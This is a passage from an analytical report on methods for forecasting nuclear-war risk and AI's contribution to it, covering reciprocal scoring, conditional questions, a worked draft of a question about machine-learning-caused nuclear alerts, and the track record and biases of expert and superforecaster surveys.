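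In a randomised trial with 1,284 participants, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no incentive for accuracy. Lehmann calls this very promising, but notes that the participants under reciprocal scoring were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they may have treated as a stand-in for the truth. The trial therefore did not test two equal teams predicting each other. Lehmann finds the evidence for such methods sparse and weak overall, partly because participants struggle to understand them.

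Secret knowledge is a particular problem for questions about AI in NC3, because forecasters who are scored against another team's median gain nothing from information that team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But an official who knows that a warning system uses machine learning cannot tell teammates. The other team's median will not reflect that fact, so the official scores best by ignoring it.

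The prize formula also needs care when probabilities are small. Karger and colleagues suggest basing it on the squared distance from the median. By that measure, someone who answers 0.1 per cent when the median is 1 per cent is closer than someone who answers 10 per cent when the median is 11 per cent, although the first answer is only a tenth of the median. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities would fix this.

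*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes an alternative in which participants report one after another and receive rewards that depend on other participants' reports. The market may close at random after any report.

#### Paired conditional questions

To estimate how much an AI development changes the risk of nuclear war, an organiser can ask forecasters for the probability of war if the development happens and if it does not. As with the events in the 2024 survey, the difference between the two probabilities may not be a causal effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes mask mandates save lives but still predicts more COVID-19 deaths if a government imposes one, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad.

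Their remedy is to specify a change that happens immediately, with everything else the same. For early warning, the pair could be:

- What is the probability of a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths within five years) before 2045?
- What would it be if every nuclear-armed state removed machine learning from its early-warning systems today and nothing else changed?

If the answers were 5 and 4.6 per cent, machine learning in early warning would account for a net 8 per cent of the risk. The change has to be immediate because forecasters asked about a change in 2035 would also have to predict what the world will be like by then.

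No state will make that change today, so nobody can score the second answer against events. Ordinary conditional questions have the same weakness when the condition is unlikely. Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024…* (2021) attracted 87 forecasters, but the site annulled it when the deadline passed without such a fatality. Reciprocal scoring at least gives forecasters a reason to think about the unlikely case.

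### Drafting a question about an AI-related alert

A nuclear alert is more likely than a nuclear war and could follow from several of AI's channels, so it is a reasonable subject for a question that people can check within a decade. A first draft might read:

> Will AI contribute to a nuclear alert before 1 January 2031? The answer is yes if credible news organisations report that a nuclear-armed state raised the readiness of its nuclear forces or considered a launch, and that an AI system contributed.

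Under one reading of the draft question, a warning crew has "considered a launch" even if it dismisses a false missile report from machine-learning software within minutes. This threshold is far too low, because American crews held dozens or hundreds of first-stage warning conferences a year around 1980. The question also does not define AI, and a loose definition would include the rule-based software behind Petrov's false alarm.

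Suppose a forged video shows a president announcing a strike, and a rival puts its missile forces on higher alert. This would probably count under the draft question, but someone would have to establish that AI made the video. If the two countries were already close to war, the alert might have happened anyway.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. If Pakistan had raised its nuclear readiness in response, the draft question could have resolved yes merely because an air-defence system that tracked the missile used some machine learning. India first blamed a technical malfunction, and months later dismissed three officers for not following procedure, so a question resolved in the first week could have recorded the wrong cause.

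Finally, a state might keep an AI-related alert classified. The draft question would then resolve "no", and readers would take this as evidence that no alert had occurred.

A revised version deals with most of these problems:

> Will it be public knowledge by 1 January 2036 that false information from a machine-learning system caused a nuclear alert between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?

1. A nuclear alert begins when one of the nine nuclear-armed states raises the readiness of its nuclear forces, or when officials tell someone who can order a launch that a nuclear attack may be under way. Exercises do not count, nor do checks that warning crews complete among themselves.
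2. A machine-learning system is software that learned the relevant behaviour from data instead of following rules that people wrote. It can belong to anyone.
3. False information is a wrong detection, assessment or recommendation by the system, or text, sound, images or video that someone used it to fabricate.
4. The information caused the alert if the alert would probably not have happened without it. The presence of machine learning elsewhere in the same systems is not enough.
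5. A panel of seven specialists in nuclear forces and machine learning, from at least three countries, decides by majority. It uses only published evidence and may disbelieve an official admission or denial.
6. The panel votes one year after the first public report, or on 1 January 2036 if that is sooner. It can change a "no" to a "yes" if new evidence appears before that date.

The false alarm now counts only if it reaches a leader or raises readiness, and the forged video counts only if the panel thinks it was decisive. A launch like India's does not count unless false information from machine learning led to the alert. A classified event still resolves no, but the wording no longer implies that nothing happened. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would also resolve no, because it led to preparations for a boarding, not a nuclear alert.

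Forecasters should also estimate how likely such an alert is, and how likely it is to become public if it happens. The organisers can score those two answers reciprocally and score the main answer against the panel's verdict. The deadline for disclosure can change the answer. Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s, so a question written in 1983 with a five-year deadline would have resolved no.

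The revised question covers only harm, so it can help estimate how much risk AI adds but not how much it prevents. A companion question could ask whether machine learning will lead officials to dismiss a false alarm from another system. But governments might publicise such successes and hide failures, so comparing the two answers could make AI's net effect look better than it is.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer could change a forecast of nuclear catastrophe. In their March 2022 forecasts, the Metaculus team counted two false alarms in 50 years that could have led to nuclear escalation, or 4 per cent a year, which gives about 15 per cent over four years. If machine learning caused a third of such alarms, and half of those became public by 2036, the probability of a "yes" would be about 2.5 per cent. If a "yes" would double someone's forecast of nuclear catastrophe, then by the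 formula used for the 2024 survey's events, ruling out such an alert would lower that forecast by about 2.6 per cent of its current value.

A more common event with a smaller effect could be more informative. An event that has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would raise the forecast by a fifth corresponds to about 9 per cent of the current risk. Examples include an official admission that a warning system uses machine learning, or another false AI report that causes conventional forces to move.

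Interviews can help find such events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of the risk from AI. They also estimated how much each answer would reveal about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Repeating the exercise with nuclear specialists, and with nuclear catastrophe as the outcome, would show which AI developments they think are worth watching.

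## How far the forecasts can be trusted

A few forecasts of nuclear war are now old enough to check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts and other well-informed people in 1997, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored their answers a quarter of a century later. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* in 2005. The Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national security experts over six months and discussed the poll in *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (2015).

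| Survey | Event | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 (11 proliferation experts) | A nuclear weapon used in combat, not as a warning shot | 5% by 2007, 11% by 2022, 29% by 2047 (averages) | Has not happened |
| Lugar, 2005 (about 80 experts) | An attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere | 10% by 2010, 20% by 2015 (medians) | Did not happen |
| PS21, 2015 (50 experts) | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 5% or 6.8%, by 2040 or 2030 | Has not happened |

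Even the record of people's answers is unreliable. Williams and colleagues describe the 29 per cent as a median from surveys in 1988 and 1997, but Tetlock and colleagues asked about nuclear war only in 1997 and report an average. For the PS21 poll, Williams and colleagues give 5 per cent over 25 years in their text and 6.8 per cent by 2030 in a table, which work out at 0.2 and 0.45 per cent a year respectively.

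The 29 per cent also needs updating. Someone who held the 1997 experts' average views, and then saw 25 years pass without nuclear use, should have put the chance for the remaining years to 2047 at (29 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11), or 20 per cent.

Lugar's respondents also forecast how many states would acquire nuclear weapons, which is easier to judge. Their median forecast was two new nuclear-armed states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has become one since, with its first test in 2006. Most respondents were about right for 2010, but only eight of 77 had expected fewer than two new nuclear states by 2015, and only three of 63 by 2025. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), one respondent called the findings pessimistic. The survey is also a weak guide to war between states, because 79 per cent of respondents thought terrorists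 were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. Lugar also warned that it was not a scientific poll.

### What a quiet decade proves

No nuclear attack took place between 2005 and 2015, but that does not show that a forecast of 20 per cent was too high. Suppose one expert had said 20 per cent and another 2 per cent, and an observer trusted them equally. The first forecast implies an 80 per cent chance of no attack in the decade, and the second implies 98 per cent. After a decade without an attack, the observer's confidence in the lower forecast should have risen from 50 per cent to 98 ÷ (98 + 80), or 55 per cent. It would take 15 such decades to push it above 95 per cent. A single attack would be ten times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, which would outweigh the evidence from more than a century without one.

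Considering several forecasts together gives slightly stronger evidence. Lugar's respondents also gave medians of 20 per cent to a major biological attack by terrorists within ten years and 40 per cent to a radioactive "dirty bomb" that affected a large part of a city, and neither happened. If the medians were right and the three risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all three was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38 per cent. That outcome was about 2.6 times as likely if all three were nearly impossible, though Lugar pointed out that the risks are not independent, which weakens the evidence.

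Accuracy scores have the same problem. Tetlock's proliferation experts did better than the other participants on nuclear war, with an average error of 0.01 against 0.06 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, because they had given lower probabilities to something that didn't happen. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the same answers as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

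### How the 2022 forecasters have done

The 2022 tournament included many short-range questions, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants. However, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

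The median of participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answer. There is weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. This supports using medians for nuclear risk, but the no-change rule gives nuclear war a probability of zero, so it will appear very accurate until a war starts.

Both groups did badly on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

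| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. One of the systems, an experimental OpenAI model, wrote its proofs without external aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

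The institute found that the experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this may be because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

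An earlier experiment suggests that some groups of forecasters learn faster than others. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved but the superforecasters had not.

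### Disagreement by a factor of 100 billion billion

The scored questions were mostly about tests, prices and slow trends. Escalation to nuclear war is harder. In 2024 Kwong, Bartoux and Acton ran three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment, on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would climb from one threshold to the next:

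1. 100 more deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear strike on an American state

For one China crisis, estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, a strike on an American state, ranged from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10²¹, a difference of 20 orders of magnitude.

Part of this spread comes from multiplying the chances of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance ends up at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1 per cent ends up at one in 10 billion. But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. Assuming that a crisis ended in a strike on an American state, they gave the route they thought most likely an average probability of 70 to 75 per cent. Yet for every crisis, the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely.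 They also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after someone used a nuclear weapon.

A participant's field made no difference to the estimates. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton attribute the spread in the estimates to real ignorance about escalation, not to forecasting as a method. The method probably contributed too, since they report that some participants still struggled with conditional probabilities after practising them, and they set no time limit for the crises. The spread was too large to tell whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China. Such data would not show a change of a fifth, the effect the 2024 experts expected from limits on AI in NC3.

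### How the answer format moves small numbers

The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public about human extinction in two formats. People who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. That difference would turn 1 per cent into one in 100 million. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds make them think of rare events such as winning a lottery or being struck by lightning.

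A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as one commenter replied, a much smaller effect could still change an estimate a thousandfold. The effect probably matters most for estimates of extinction. The 2024 superforecasters were clearly willing to go below 1 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths), since a quarter of them answered 0.15 per cent or less.

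Tetlock's 1997 scale distorted the answers in a different way. It allowed only multiples of 10 per cent, and the instructions were to round down to zero if the true answer seemed closer to zero than to 10. On the questions about borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, 65 per cent of answers were zero. The experts' average of 5 per cent for nuclear use by 2007 could therefore come from five of them answering 10 per cent and six answering zero.

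People also tend to stay too close to their first answer when a question extends to later dates. In the same surveys, most participants who gave a country at least a 10 per cent chance of change within five years gave ten- and 25-year figures lower than their five-year figure implies. This tendency could help explain why the yearly nuclear risk in the tournament's forecasts seems to fall after 2050. If so, it could also have hidden a rise that participants expected from AI.

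### Who answers, and what they know

The experts in the 2022 tournament were an unusual group, especially those who finished. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risks, and then stayed, were more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues.

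Estimates also reflect forecasters' general outlook. Participants who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons as high too. In 1997, people who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war (correlations of 0.55 to 0.77, depending on the period). The number of countries they expected to acquire nuclear weapons made almost no difference.

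Specialist knowledge improves forecasts on some subjects but not others. Tetlock and colleagues found that when experts on proliferation gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for everyone else. The follow-up paper *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that their advantage grew on longer-range forecasts, but suggests that the questions may have been easy. Experts on borders and secession had no advantage on their own subject.

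Estimating how AI changes the probability of nuclear war requires knowledge of both fields, and specialists in one may not know the other. The scores above measure people on one field at a time, so they don't measure how well specialists or generalists combine the two.

### The case for publishing numbers anyway

Officials act on probabilities even when nobody writes them down. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5 to 15 per cent would have been extremely serious. The Carnegie Endowment study cites both cases as a reason to learn how uncertain such figures are.

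Words convey probabilities less precisely than numbers do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Friedman and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when exact percentages were replaced with the broad ranges that words convey. Their evidence comes from questions with known outcomes, so it supports using numbers in general more than it supports any particular figure for nuclear war.

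A more modest argument for forecasting is that people learn something by trying. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras doubts that anyone can determine the risk precisely, but asks whether the attempt could still produce insights for policy. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton think their own exercise did. Their participants' estimates implied that if the adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before 100 people had died, which makes early alerts a promising target for prevention. They advise forecasters to round to one significant figure and to publish the spread beside the median. By that standard, the 2024 experts' median of 5 per cent should appear with its interquartile range of 1 to 18.5 per cent.

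### Are shares more reliable than probabilities?

AI's share of the risk is a ratio, so any error that multiplies the risk with AI and the risk without it by the same factor cancels out. General pessimism, disagreement about base rates and doubts about nuclear winter mostly change both risks by the same proportion.

Some evidence suggests that people agree more about ratios than about absolute probabilities. At the Carnegie workshops, the ranking of steps by how much it would help to make them less likely was fairly consistent across the three rivalries, although the probabilities were not. Part of that consistency comes from the calculation, because most routes to a strike on an American state pass through the last few steps. In the 2024 survey, experts and superforecasters differed fivefold on the chance of a catastrophe but much less on how far a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply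 it (by 2.3 and 1.9, respectively).

The spread narrows less for AI. The middle half of the experts' forecasts of catastrophe covered an 18-fold range, and the reductions they expected from the AI policy still covered a tenfold range, from 4 to 40 per cent.

Adding the same error to both figures distorts the share of the risk attributed to AI. Suppose someone believes the risk is 0.2 per cent with AI and 0.1 per cent without it, so that AI accounts for 50 per cent of the risk. If the percentage format pushes both answers up by one percentage point, they become 1.2 and 1.1, and the share falls to 8 per cent. Rounding can reduce the share to zero, since 1.2 and 0.9 both round to 1. Asking for the relative risk directly, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids these problems, though people may then settle on convenient values such as 0.8 or 0.9.

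Mistakes about AI also do not cancel out in the share of the risk due to AI, because they affect only the estimate of risk with AI. If AI multiplies the risk by 1.5 but a forecaster who has underestimated its progress says 1.25, the calculated share is 20 per cent instead of 33. The forecasters' worst errors in 2022 were about AI, so the share depends on the least reliable part of their judgment.

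The share of the risk attributed to AI is also harder to check than the total. If two forecasters both put the risk of nuclear war at 5 per cent, but one attributes a tenth of it to AI and the other attributes half, they give the same probability of avoiding a war. No number of years without one can therefore show which forecaster is right. Even a war could help show this only if investigators could establish what part AI had played.
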